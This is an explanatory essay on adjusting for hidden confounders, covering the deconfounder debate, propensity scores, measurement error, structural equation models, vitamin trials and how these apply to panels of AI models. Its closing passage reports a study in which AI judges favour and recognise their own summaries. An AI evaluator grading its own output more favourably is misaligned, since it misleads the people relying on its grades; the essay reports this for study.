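A regression with many proxies uses the hidden factor without estimating it. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposes the deconfounder, a method that estimates the factor and then adjusts for the estimate. It is meant for studying many possible causes of one outcome at once.

Wang and Blei's main example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder, because certain actors appear in action films, which also tend to earn more than comedies. The producer first fits a factor model to the cast lists alone. The model gives each film a set of hidden values chosen so that, among films with the same values, one actor's appearance doesn't help predict another's. The producer then checks the model by hiding some of the casting data and seeing how well the model predicts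 it. The last step is to regress revenue on the actors and the estimated hidden values, which Wang and Blei call the substitute confounder.

A confounder that influences the casting of several actors must make their appearances correlated. If the substitute accounts for every correlation between actors, no such confounder can be left over. A confounder that influences only one actor doesn't create these correlations, so the method has to assume that the data include every confounder of this kind. Wang and Blei point out that this assumption is weaker than the usual one, that there are no hidden confounders at all, and that the fit of the factor model can be tested.

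Other statisticians soon found gaps in the argument. Imai and Jiang, in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), thought the idea opened up a new area of research but showed that the data do not determine the causal effects without further restrictions. These restrictions may severely limit where the method applies. Ogburn and colleagues gave two counterexamples to the central claim in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Wang and Blei responded with two new assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these were sufficient but thought they raised new problems for the original theorems.

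Much of the dispute concerns pinpointing, the assumption that the observed causes determine the hidden confounder exactly. In the notation above, this means that *v* is zero. The formula for *v* shows that, unless some proxy is perfect, *v* reaches zero only as the number of proxies grows without limit, and only if their errors are uncorrelated.

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, proved that the factor model is unnecessary under these conditions. The substitute confounder is calculated from the causes, so it adds no information to them. An ordinary regression of the outcome on all the causes, if it is flexible enough, approaches the right answer as the number of causes grows, and the analyst doesn't need to know the form of the factor model. In the simplest case, with one confounder that affects all the causes and the outcome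 equally, their formula for the remaining bias reduces to *r*/(1 + *mr*), where *m* is the number of other causes.

The proof therefore supports ordinary adjustment, and the simulations show that adjustment improves as the number of causes grows. With a strong confounder behind every cause, the average error of ordinary regression was 0.333 with three causes, 0.100 with ten and 0.011 with 200. An analyst who could observe the confounder would have had an error of 0.010. One version of the deconfounder estimates the effects of only some causes and replaces the rest with the substitute confounder. When every cause had a true effect of 10, this version's average error was also 10, and adding causes did not reduce it.

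*The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019) describes the deconfounder as trading more variance for less confounding bias. But when Grimmer and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions of a published simulation with 1,000 patients and two drugs, the deconfounder's estimates varied about twenty times as much as those of ordinary regression and had slightly more bias. Two drugs are far fewer than the method needs in theory, but the method's developers had chosen this example to illustrate it.

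Both methods gave implausible estimates on the film data, which cover 901 actors and 2,828 films. The deconfounder ranked Stan Lee, the comic book writer, as the most valuable actor, although his cameos in Marvel films add up to about 200 seconds. It estimated that casting him multiplied a film's revenue by 9.29 and earned the studios an extra $15.5 billion in total. Ordinary regression estimated a multiple of 9.31. When Grimmer and colleagues refitted the factor model, Courteney Cox ranked first instead, with a multiple of 15.32.

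Lee appeared in films with enormous budgets, and a film's budget influences both who is cast and how much it earns, so budget is the kind of shared confounder that the deconfounder should detect. Adjusting for budget directly took Lee out of the top five and lowered the largest multiple to 6.93, which is still hard to believe. Adjusting for this one measured confounder improved the estimates more than using casting patterns across 901 actors did. Grimmer and colleagues therefore recommend neither method as a replacement for careful research design, even though they prove that one of them works in the limit.

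In *Substitute Adjustment via Recovery of Latent Variables*, Adams and Hansen (2025) partly defend the deconfounder. They agree that recovering a hidden variable exactly from a finite number of causes is implausible, but find that the harm from imperfect recovery can be small.

When a hidden variable sorts the data into a fixed number of groups, analysts can estimate those groups from the observed variables and adjust for them. Other things being equal, the error from using estimated groups instead of the true ones is at most proportional to the square root of the share of rows assigned to the wrong group. That share can fall very quickly as variables are added, if the groups differ on enough of them. In simulations with ten groups, about 7% of rows were misassigned with 125 variables and about 2% with 175. With 200 variables or more and a large enough sample, the estimates were almost as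 accurate as with the true groups. When the simulation also included strong confounding by variables outside the data, adjusting for the estimated groups did better than several kinds of regression on the observed variables alone.

This is consistent with Grimmer and colleagues' proof, which concerns what happens as the number of causes grows without limit. Adams and Hansen study finite numbers of causes, where a correct assumption about the hidden variable can make better use of limited data. They note that the groups can be estimated from data without outcomes, and that such data are often much more plentiful. The simulations assume that the variables are independent within each group and that the analyst knows how many groups there are. Adams and Hansen acknowledge that such assumptions are strong and can be hard to justify in practice. They also distinguish the adjusted association, which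 their method estimates, from the causal effect, which may differ.

### Sixty thousand covariates

Health records come closer than most data to having unlimited proxies. A hospital may never record how severe a patient's illness is, but it records prescriptions, tests and diagnoses that depend on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues study the effect of adjusting for all of these proxies in *Adjusting for Indirectly Measured Confounding Using Large-Scale Propensity Score*.

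A propensity score is a patient's estimated probability of receiving one treatment instead of another, given the covariates. Researchers match or group patients with similar scores so that the treatment groups are alike on average. They usually choose a few dozen covariates from medical knowledge. The large-scale version includes everything recorded before treatment, except variables that predict the treatment but have no plausible connection to the outcome. Researchers then check whether the groups are balanced on every covariate.

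Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers compared drugs for high blood pressure using about 60,000 covariates. Most of the databases lacked patients' blood pressure before treatment, an obvious confounder, but one had it. When the researchers left it out of the adjustment in that database, the other covariates nearly balanced it, and the estimated effect was the same as when they included it. Another team removed every variable related to cardiology and found that the remaining covariates still balanced the missing ones, though demographic variables alone did not.

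Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on two blood pressure drugs, hydrochlorothiazide and lisinopril, with chronic kidney disease as one of the outcomes. Type 2 diabetes is a known confounder. They estimated the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients on the two drugs develop the disease, with and without all the diabetes-related variables. With covariates chosen by experts, leaving those variables out moved the ratio from 0.86 to 0.77. With more than 60,000 covariates, leaving them out moved it from 0.89 to 0.84.

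The large set of covariates thus reduced the shift by a little under half. That is a real gain, but 60,000 proxies did not fully replace one missing confounder. Diabetes is also a favourable case, because it leads to tests, prescriptions and other illnesses that leave traces in the records. A disposition to take risks, like the one that might underlie Press's survey answers, may leave far fewer. Nobody knows the true hazard ratio, so the comparison shows which method is less sensitive to the omission but cannot establish which is more accurate.

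Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 patients with 100 covariates and a known effect. When the covariates determined the hidden confounder almost exactly, adjusting for them worked as well as adjusting for the confounder itself. As the researchers added noise to the confounder, the estimate moved towards the one that ignored the confounder. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the adjusted estimate lies between the true effect and the estimate that uses only the measured confounders, so adding proxies may not help much but does no harm. One condition is that the hidden confounder pushes both treatment and outcome in a consistent direction.

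### When a proxy predicts the supposed cause too well

Sensitivity analysis is the usual way to test a study's result against a single hidden confounder. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (Dalal, Horng and colleagues, 2026) shows that two studies can look equally safe in this analysis even when one is much more biased than the other.

In two simulated studies of 1,000 people each, a hidden confounder influences both the exposure (the supposed cause) and the outcome, and the analyst adjusts for a proxy with a reliability of 0.8. The studies give similar estimated effects (3.48 and 3.32) and similar robustness values (0.83 and 0.84). A robustness value is the share of the remaining variance, in both the exposure and the outcome, that a hidden confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. But the true effects are 2.4 and 3.0,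 so the first estimate is too high by about 1.1 and the second by about 0.3.

The studies differ in how closely the exposure follows the confounder. In the first, the exposure is almost a copy of it, and the proxy therefore predicts the exposure well. Dalal and colleagues derive the bias as

*g* × *e* × *s* / *w*,

where *g* is the confounder's effect on the outcome, *e* is the variance of the proxy's error, *s* is the slope from regressing the exposure on the proxy, and *w* is the variance of the exposure that the proxy does not explain. The slope and the unexplained variance can both be calculated from the data. When *s*/*w* is large, a given amount of error in the proxy does more damage.

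The formula gives a bias of 1.00 for the first study and 0.29 for the second, close to the bias in the simulated samples. Before adjustment, the biases in the same set-up are 1.00 and 1.12, so adjustment removes about three quarters of the bias in the second study but almost none in the first. Cutting the variance of the proxy's error to a fifth of its current value would reduce the second study's bias to 0.07, but the first study's would still be 0.99. High loadings are again the problem, because once the proxy has accounted for most of the exposure, nearly everything left in the exposure is the part of the confounder that the proxy missed.

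Dalal and colleagues argue that this has happened to research on smoking. Richer and poorer Americans once smoked at similar rates, but smoking has become concentrated among the poor. The researchers used age, race, education and an index of household income relative to the poverty line to predict who smoked in US health surveys from 1971–74 and 2015–16. When a male smoker and a male non-smoker were picked at random, the smoker had the higher predicted chance of smoking 61% of the time in the older survey and about 70% in the newer one. For women, the figure rose from 65% to about 70%.

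The ratio *s*/*w* for the poverty index also rose in size, from almost zero to between 0.22 and 0.39. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the coefficients for the older survey are hundreds of times smaller, which suggests that it recorded the index in different units. Even if the older index was in hundredths, the ranges for the two periods do not overlap, so the ratio probably did rise. The rise means that an error of a given size in measuring social position would now distort an estimate of the harm from smoking more than it would have in the 1970s, but it doesn't cast doubt on the harm itself.

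In Dalal and colleagues' set-up, the proxy is related to the exposure only through the hidden confounder, and adjusting for it cannot increase the bias. Adjusting for a covariate that influences the exposure directly can increase it. Suppose a hidden confounder accounts for 25% of the variance in the exposure, and a measured variable connected to the outcome only through the exposure accounts for 64%. Adjusting for the measured variable removes that 64%, none of which is confounded. The confounded part stays the same size but now makes up 25 of the remaining 36 percentage points, so the bias in the estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

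Epidemiologists call such a variable an instrument, and Zhang and colleagues remove instruments before they calculate propensity scores. Their software can find covariates that correlate strongly with the treatment, but some of these may be confounders. To tell instruments from confounders, they use medical knowledge to judge whether a variable could affect the outcome, and they keep the variable when that is unclear.

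## The case for modelling the hidden factor and its measurement error

Ordinary regression, propensity scores and the deconfounder all substitute a measured or estimated variable for the hidden factor and treat the two as the same. Westfall and Yarkoni think this substitution is the real mistake. For example, a researcher who adjusts for one survey question about income usually reports a claim about income, despite having tested only a claim about that question.

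### Two regressions

The regression that researchers have in mind is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T*₁ + β₂*T*₂ + *e*,

where *Y* is the outcome, *T*₁ is the trait of interest and *T*₂ is the confounder. Both *T*s are latent, so nobody can run this regression. Researchers run one with a proxy for each, *X*₁ for the trait and *X*₂ for the confounder. The null hypothesis concerns the latent variables: with *T*₂ held constant, the trait and the outcome have a partial correlation of zero. But researchers reject it when *X*₁ has a significant coefficient with *X*₂ as the covariate.

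If *X*₂ contained no error, they would reject a true null hypothesis in 5% of samples, the false positive rate the usual threshold allows. Any error in *X*₂ raises this rate if the confounder is related to both the trait and the outcome. The table's last two columns give Westfall and Yarkoni's rates for conditions they consider common, from small laboratory experiments to population studies. In every row, the confounder accounts for the whole association between trait and outcome, and the two proxies are equally reliable.

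| Sample size | Confounder's correlation with trait and with outcome | Spurious partial correlation (reliability 0.4) | Smallest significant partial correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 48% | 16% |
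| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 76% | 25% |

The two middle columns show where the rates come from. Write *r* for the confounder's correlation with the trait and with the outcome, and *q* for the reliability of the proxies. The two proxies then correlate at *qr*, the covariate correlates with the outcome at √*q* × *r*, and the trait's proxy correlates with the outcome at √*q* × *r*². The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore

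√*q* × *r*² − *qr* × √*q* × *r* = √*q* × *r*²(1 − *q*).

The spurious partial correlation does not depend on sample size. When *r* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.4, it is 0.035. A larger sample lowers the smallest correlation that an analyst can distinguish from zero. With 3,000 people that limit is 0.036, so about half of all samples exceed it by chance. The table understates how quickly the false-positive rate rises with sample size, because *r* falls from row to row. With *r* fixed at 0.3, the rate is about 7% for 120 people, 48% for 3,000 and practically 100% for 30,000.

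The formula also explains why Westfall and Yarkoni find the most false positives at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. The product √*q*(1 − *q*) is zero when *q* is 0 or 1, and largest when *q* is one third. When *q* is near 0, the proxy for the trait is too noisy to correlate significantly with anything, and when *q* is near 1, adjusting for the proxy for the confounder removes the confounding. This peak appears only if both proxies get worse together. If the researcher measures the trait exactly and only the covariate is poor, √*q* drops out and the spurious association keeps growing as the covariate gets worse. The false-positive rate in the ice cream example was as high as 92% partly because the sales figures were exact.

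Two noisy measures of a single trait will often each predict an outcome while the other is held constant, so it is also a mistake to conclude from this result that they measure different things. When each measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the trait correlates with the outcome at 0.5, both are significant predictors in more than 65% of samples of 300. Likewise, a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark could each predict some outcome after controlling for the other even if both measured the same ability.

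### Wrong sizes and wrong signs

In *Problems with "incremental validity"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts the warning about residual confounding but objects to framing it in terms of false positives, because he doubts that any effect is exactly zero. He also thinks it is a mistake to sort predictors into those that matter and those that don't.

The objection does not remove the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni give an example in which the effect is small but real. The true partial correlation is 0.01, the confounder is strong, the proxies have a reliability of 0.4, and the sample is 100 people. The average estimate is 0.22, and 95% of the estimates fall between 0.02 and 0.40, which excludes the true value. An analyst who never tested a null hypothesis would still overestimate the association about twentyfold. Yarkoni replied under Gelman's post that he agreed about false positives in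 psychology, but that the paper kept the conventional language because people tend to ignore work that attacks more than one statistical dogma at a time.

Even the direction of an adjusted association can be wrong. Lord (1972), in *Significance Test for a Partial Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, warned that nobody can safely infer the sign of the partial correlation between true scores from the one between error-laden scores. Suppose only the covariate contains error. As in the ice cream example, let *a* be the correlation of the two variables of interest, and *b* and *c* their correlations with the covariate. The numerator of the ordinary partial correlation is *a* − *bc*. With the hidden factor itself as the covariate, it would be

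*a* − *bc*/*q*.

If *a* is 0.30, *b* and *c* are both 0.5 and the covariate's reliability is 0.7, the ordinary partial correlation is +0.07 and the corrected one is −0.09. Lord added that the corrected correlation sometimes has an overwhelming sampling error, and he developed a test for cases where knowing the sign is enough.

### Structural equation models

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling (SEM), which jointly estimates the quality of the proxies and the relations among the latent variables. The analyst first states which measured variables reflect which latent variable, and gives each measured variable an error term.

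The correlations among the proxies determine the loadings. If three tests of one ability correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and they correlate only because of that ability, the square of the first test's loading must be 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. Its loading is therefore 0.9, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.7. Two tests would give only one correlation for two unknown loadings, so estimating the loadings takes at least three proxies unless the analyst imposes further restrictions.

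The analyst then adds the regression of the outcome on the latent variables. The model must let the latent variables correlate, because otherwise it contains no confounding to remove. Software estimates the loadings, error variances and coefficients that best reproduce the observed variances and correlations. It usually does this by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the data most probable. Finally, the analyst tests β₁, the coefficient of the latent trait.

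Westfall and Yarkoni compared the two methods on 604 adults who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Both measure extraversion, and personality researchers consider the two versions essentially identical, so neither should predict behaviour once the other is held constant. In ordinary regressions, both versions appeared to make separate contributions to many of 60 kinds of behaviour, but in the structural equation models they almost never did.

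An analyst with only one proxy for a factor can't estimate the proxy's reliability and has to assume it. Westfall and Yarkoni advise trying a range of values. In their data, a trait called honesty-humility helped predict illegal drug use after adjustment for the five standard personality traits only if the questionnaire scores had reliabilities of at least 0.78. The average reliability estimated from the individual questions was 0.74, so the evidence that honesty-humility made a separate contribution was weak at best.

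These corrections work only if their assumptions hold. Millimet and Paloyo (2026) point out in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* that the standard version requires measurement errors to be independent of each other, of the outcome's own error and of the covariates. Benchmarks with the same format could easily have correlated errors. The proxies must also reflect the factors the analyst assigned them to. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2018) offers a partial check. If a single factor underlies a set of variables, adjusting for some of them must move the correlation between two others towards zero without changing its sign, so a stronger or reversed correlation is evidence against a single factor.

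Loadings may also differ between groups. If a proxy follows the factor less closely in one group and the analyst assumes equal loadings, the factor's coefficient as a predictor should be too large in that group, according to *The consequences of ignoring measurement invariance for path coefficients*. This could happen in a panel that mixes small and large AI models, if the small ones mostly guess on a difficult benchmark.

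SEM also needs far more data. The next table gives the approximate sample sizes needed to detect a real association 80% of the time in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations. The trait and the confounder were strongly related, and only the covariate was measured with error.

| True partial correlation | Perfect covariate | Covariate with reliability 0.8 | Covariate with reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
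| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

When a covariate measures the confounder unreliably, it is hard to tell how much of the association is due to the confounder. SEM therefore gives wider confidence intervals, but ordinary regression usually gives significant results more readily as the covariate gets worse. SEM needs fewer people when the confounder is only weakly related to the trait and the outcome. In that case, about 110 people were enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.3, even with a reliability of 0.4.

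Most panels of AI models fall short of these numbers. Wang, Han and colleagues had up to 22 AI models, too few to detect a partial correlation of 0.3 reliably even with a perfect measure of capability. Jackson's rule of thumb, cited in *Childhood environmental adversity is not linked to lower levels of cooperative behaviour*, is 20 cases per estimated parameter. A statistical model with three benchmarks for capability, one trait and one outcome has 11 parameters, so it would need 220 AI models.

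Gelman approves of latent variables but doubts that structural equation modelling (SEM) is the remedy. In his experience it often makes things worse, because researchers use it to separate influences that their data cannot separate. He thinks that part of the solution is to give up some of the traditional goals. Yarkoni isn't fond of SEM either, but his co-author persuaded him that his objection is to how people commonly use it. The sample sizes above support Gelman to some extent. A researcher who fitted an SEM to a panel of 22 models and reported the result honestly would probably have to say that the question can't be answered from the data.

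### Model size, capabilities and scores

Kearns uses a large public leaderboard to compare ways of estimating the capabilities behind benchmark scores. Some researchers had applied the psychologists' factor model, in which scores depend only on latent factors and error. But a language model's size, the number of values adjusted in training, is a known design parameter that predicts performance on most tasks, and people have no equivalent. If the factor model omits size, some factor has to account for the rise in scores that comes with it, and the largest factor tends to become a proxy for size.

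Other researchers had started from scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from a model's size or the computing power used to train it. One version reduces the scores to a few principal components, weighted sums that capture as much of the variance as possible, and treats these as capabilities. Kearns shows that this amounts to a factor model with the error set to zero. Odd phrasing in one benchmark's instructions may lower some models' scores, and without an error term, this changes the estimates of their capabilities.

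Kearns's structured capabilities model has three levels:

capabilities = *w* log *n* + residual

scores = *L* × capabilities + error

Here *n* is the model's size, *w* gives the effect of size on each capability, and *L* holds the loadings. Models of the same size can differ in capability, and their scores can differ even when their capabilities are the same. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation, in which accuracy starts at the level of random guessing, rises, and flattens near 100%.

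The data cover 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between two subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the variation that model size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between subtasks, but far from all of it.

In the plain factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size. But a third model in the same thesis, with transformed scores and no information about size, gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. The split therefore seems to come from the S-shaped curve rather than from including size.

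The fit statistics are mixed too. With the transformed scores, adding size improved AIC and BIC, two measures that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, by about 3,300 points each, as one would expect if size helps to predict the scores at all. Three other measures became slightly worse. CFI, for which higher is better, fell from 0.984 to 0.978. RMSEA rose from 0.062 to 0.068 and SRMR from 0.011 to 0.014, and for both of these lower is better. Kearns considers the fit of both models acceptable by the usual standards.

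Kearns then tested prediction by leaving out each of the 19 subtasks in turn and estimating capabilities from the other 18. A relation fitted to the lower four fifths of the scores on the omitted subtask was used to predict the top fifth. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 subtasks, but the difference in error was not significant (*p* = 0.637). That test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, and pairing them by subtask gives a *p*-value of about 0.18. A single subtask, temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the difference. Without it, the mean squared error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

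So the thesis supports including an error term more strongly than it supports any particular list of capabilities. Kearns made no causal claims and included no safety benchmarks, so nobody has yet used the model to adjust a safety claim. To do that, an evaluator would have to run the safety tests on the same large set of models and know each model's size, which many commercial developers do not publish. Size alone would be a poor substitute for capability as a covariate, because it accounted for only about half of the variance even in the plain model's largest factor, the one most closely related to size.

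### Averages as covariates

When there are too few AI models for SEM, researchers usually average several benchmarks into a capability composite and adjust for that. The economists Millimet and Paloyo study the same practice with indices of health, wealth and institutional quality. Applying their results to AI is an inference, but the algebra is the same. In their regression, a weighted sum of measurements (here the composite) replaces a latent construct (capability), and the coefficient of interest may be that of another variable (the safety trait).

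An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. The proxy error is the difference between the composite and true capability. The estimated effect of capability is consistent if, among models with the same trait score, the proxy error is uncorrelated with the composite. The trait's coefficient is consistent only if the proxy error is uncorrelated with the trait among models with the same composite. The composite weights that satisfy the first condition depend on the true capabilities, so no one can calculate them, and they generally do not satisfy the second.

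Millimet and Paloyo prove that no weighted sum can guarantee consistent estimates of both coefficients. They call this a "near" impossibility result because it has two exceptions. Consistent estimates are possible if the trait adds no information about capability beyond the benchmarks, or if the proxy error is negatively related to true capability by exactly the right amount.

An evaluator might reply that only the trait's coefficient matters. If the benchmarks reflect capability with independent errors, though, no choice of weights gets that one right either. Its bias is

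β × δ × (1 − σ) / (1 − *R*²),

where β is the effect of capability on the outcome, δ is the slope from regressing capability on the trait, σ is the composite's reliability, and *R*² is the share of the composite's variance that the trait accounts for. Millimet and Paloyo derive this for principal components, and the same steps work for any weighted sum. Better weights can raise σ but cannot bring it to 1 while every benchmark contains error.

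The bias may still be small. Two benchmarks that each have a reliability of 0.8 make a composite with a reliability of 0.89. If all variables are standardised and β and δ are both 0.6, the bias is 0.06, which would be small compared with the chance error in a panel of 22 models, but it rises to 0.32 if β and δ are both 0.9.

Wang, Han and colleagues' composite averages standardised scores, so it is what economists call a mean *z*-score index. In the worst of Millimet and Paloyo's simulations, adjusting for such an index gave false positives for the other variable 81% of the time. Adjusting for the first principal component, which gives the most weight to whatever varies most, including noise, did little better, at 74%. Those figures come from samples of 500 or 2,000, and the basic design had three indicators with reliabilities of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.09. Established AI benchmarks are probably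 more reliable, and panels of AI systems are much smaller, so the 81% is not an estimate of the false-positive rate in AI research.

The choice of index can also determine the result in real data. Millimet and Paloyo related the health of 429 US congressional districts to the change in the Republican vote share between 2020 and 2024, using different sets of health measures and ways of combining them. Depending on the index, one standard deviation of worse health was associated with anything from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 2.3. But when they reanalysed a study of overconfidence and political ideology, the direction of the results hardly depended on the index.

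One simple improvement is to enter the benchmarks into the regression as separate covariates. If they all reflect capability on the same scale, the regression finds the weights that minimise the bias. This cut the worst false-positive rate to 43%, but each extra covariate leaves less information for estimating the adjusted correlation, and a small panel has little to begin with. Another method uses some benchmarks as instruments for another, so that only the variation they share counts as capability. Its worst false-positive rate was about 24%, but it fails if the benchmarks' errors are correlated.

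All of this assumes that capability produces the scores. It could instead be a summary of separate skills, as wealth is a sum of assets. In that case, the composite is wrong if it gives MMLU and GPQA the wrong weights or leaves out skills such as tool use, and measuring academic knowledge more precisely would not fix either problem. Millimet and Paloyo therefore ask researchers to say which of the two they mean before choosing a method.

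An evaluator with only a small panel can still calculate how reliable the composite must be for a positive association to keep its sign. In the notation used for Lord's warning, its reliability must be above *bc*/*a*. If the trait and the outcome correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.6 with the composite, the limit is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72, before any allowance for chance. The evaluator could also limit the claim to models with the same average score on MMLU and GPQA. The composite then has no measurement error, because the claim is about the composite itself, but the evaluator can no longer say that the association holds at equal capability.

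## The case for experiments

Statistical adjustment uses data on people or AI systems as they already are, whereas an experimenter changes the trait and checks whether the outcome changes with it. To find out whether ice cream causes drownings, a city could flip a coin each morning and open the ice cream stands only on heads. People would still swim more on hot days, but the stands would be no more likely to open on those days, because the weather doesn't affect the coin.

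A hidden factor creates a spurious correlation equal to the trait's loading on that factor times the outcome's loading on it. If a coin flip determines who gets the trait, the trait's loading is zero on temperature, income and every factor nobody has thought of, so each product is zero too. The experimenter doesn't have to measure the factors or even know how many there are.

Even with random assignment, chance will leave the groups slightly different in any one sample. The correlation between a coin flip and any given factor is typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.22 for 20 people and 0.007 for 20,000. Ordinary confidence intervals allow for these differences, which shrink as the sample grows, unlike residual confounding.

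### Vitamins in cohorts and trials

The vitamin C cohort study followed 19,496 people in Norfolk, England, for about four years. Those with the most vitamin C in their blood had about half the mortality of those with the least. *Relation between plasma ascorbic acid and mortality in men and women* (2001), which reported these results, concluded that eating about one more serving of fruit and vegetables a day had "encouraging prospects for possible prevention of disease". That is a causal claim, and a trial could test part of it.

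The trial randomly assigned 20,536 British adults with arterial disease or diabetes to take either vitamins C and E and beta-carotene or a placebo every day for five years. *MRC/BHF Heart Protection Study of antioxidant vitamin supplementation* (Heart Protection Study Collaborative Group, 2002) reports that 14.1% of the vitamin group and 13.5% of the placebo group died. The trial's ratio of 1.00 is for first major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, not deaths. About one participant in six did not keep to the assigned pills. The researchers still compared participants by assigned group, because people who keep taking their pills may be healthier in other ways.

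The supplements raised vitamin C in the blood by an average of 15.7 micromoles per litre. In *Use of genetic markers and gene-diet interactions for interrogating population-level causal influences*, Davey Smith (2010) therefore compares the trial's results with those for people in the Norfolk cohort whose levels differed by the same amount. The figures are relative risks of dying from coronary heart disease within five years.

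| | Adjusted for age | Adjusted for six more covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk cohort, men | 0.72 | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.95) |
| Norfolk cohort, women | 0.63 | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.90) |
| Trial, both sexes | not needed | 1.06 (0.95 to 1.16, unadjusted) |

The six covariates were blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, smoking, diabetes and supplement use. Adjusting for them hardly changed the estimates, which many analysts would have found reassuring. Press's warning about estimates that stop changing applies here, because the covariates captured little about how people had lived.

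In *Those confounded vitamins* (2004), Lawlor, Davey Smith and colleagues asked what epidemiologists could learn from the disagreement. They drew on the study of British women in which nearly half of all pairs of characteristics were correlated. A woman's vitamin levels in her sixties depended strongly on her father's job and on whether her childhood home had a bathroom or running hot water (University of Bristol, *Vitamins not associated with reduced heart disease*, 2004). Women with high levels were also less likely to smoke or be obese. A disadvantaged childhood could thus lead to both low vitamin C and heart disease, without either affecting the other.

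Lawlor, Ebrahim and colleagues later tested this explanation in *Vitamin C is not associated with coronary heart disease risk*, using ten measures of social position from childhood onwards. Davey Smith reports that the relative risk among the women was 0.88 before adjustment, 0.90 with the covariates from the Norfolk study, and 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.05) with the life-course measures added. The full set of covariates removed more than half of the association, but the researchers knew what to look for partly because the trials had already failed.

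*Which Circulating Antioxidant Vitamins Are Confounded by Socioeconomic Deprivation?* (Talwar, McConnachie and colleagues, 2010) found the same link between deprivation and low vitamin C in 2,338 Scottish adults. The pattern for vitamin E was different. For instance, people with a high waist-to-hip ratio had more of it in their blood. Deprivation therefore does not confound every vitamin in the same way, and a covariate that removes the confounding for one vitamin may not remove it for another.

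Trials and cohorts can also produce different results because they study different treatments or different people. The trial, for instance, gave three supplements together, and only to people already at high risk. This explanation is less likely for vitamin E supplements. Davey Smith and Ebrahim, in *Mendelian Randomization*, point out that the cohorts and the trials examined essentially the same supplements, taken for the same few years, and only the cohorts showed a benefit. For vitamin C, there is also genetic evidence, because people inherit variants of a gene that affects their vitamin C levels nearly at random. *Variation in the SLC23A1 gene does not influence cardiometabolic outcomes* reports that the variants do not affect heart and metabolic health as much as their effect on vitamin C would predict.

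Vitamins are a common example because the failure was so clear. *On the effect of vitamin C intake on human health* cites a comparison in which well-designed observational studies did not systematically overestimate the effects found in trials. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* describes generally good agreement in systematic reviews, yet in one of those reviews, the odds ratios from the two kinds of study differed by more than half for 62% of the topics. A large cohort study of hormone replacement therapy even got the direction of the effect wrong, reporting less cardiovascular disease among women who took it, whereas two trials found more.

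The essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* is more pessimistic. It cites a comparison by Fraker and Maynard, who had randomised results for two US jobs programmes and tried to reproduce them by regression. For one programme, none of 12 regression estimates came reasonably close to the randomised result, and for the other, four of 12 did. The essay suggests that as a network of causes grows, the indirect routes between two variables multiply faster than the direct ones, so most correlations in a large network come from shared causes. Its author admits to having no proof of this. For someone deciding whether to act on a single adjusted association, how far wrong one such estimate can be matters more than whether the estimates are right on average.

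### Two copies of one model

A developer can make two exact copies of an AI model, with the same size, training history and capabilities, including any that benchmarks don't measure. If the developer then trains one copy to refuse more harmful requests and the two perform differently at customer service, a hidden difference that existed before that training can't be the cause. In a vitamin trial, by contrast, the same person can't take both vitamins and a placebo for the same five years, so researchers can only balance hidden factors across groups.

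The developer should also train the second copy, but on something unrelated to refusal. Any further training may change a model, and the second copy, like a placebo, shows how much of the change is unrelated to the trait. The developer should repeat the training several times, because the results also depend partly on chance, such as the order of the examples. In a panel of 22 finished models, by contrast, the effect of the trait is mixed with the effects of everything else that differs between them.

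An AI judge is a language model that people use to grade text, often text by other models. Judges tend to give higher marks to their own writing, which is called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used both a correlation and an intervention to test whether this happens because a judge can identify its own text, an ability they call self-recognition. The models are long out of date, but the design is still instructive.

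"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" describes a study in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles from two datasets. Each model was then shown pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. On one of the datasets, before any further training, GPT-3.5's confidence that a summary was its own correlated at 0.41 with its preference for that summary.

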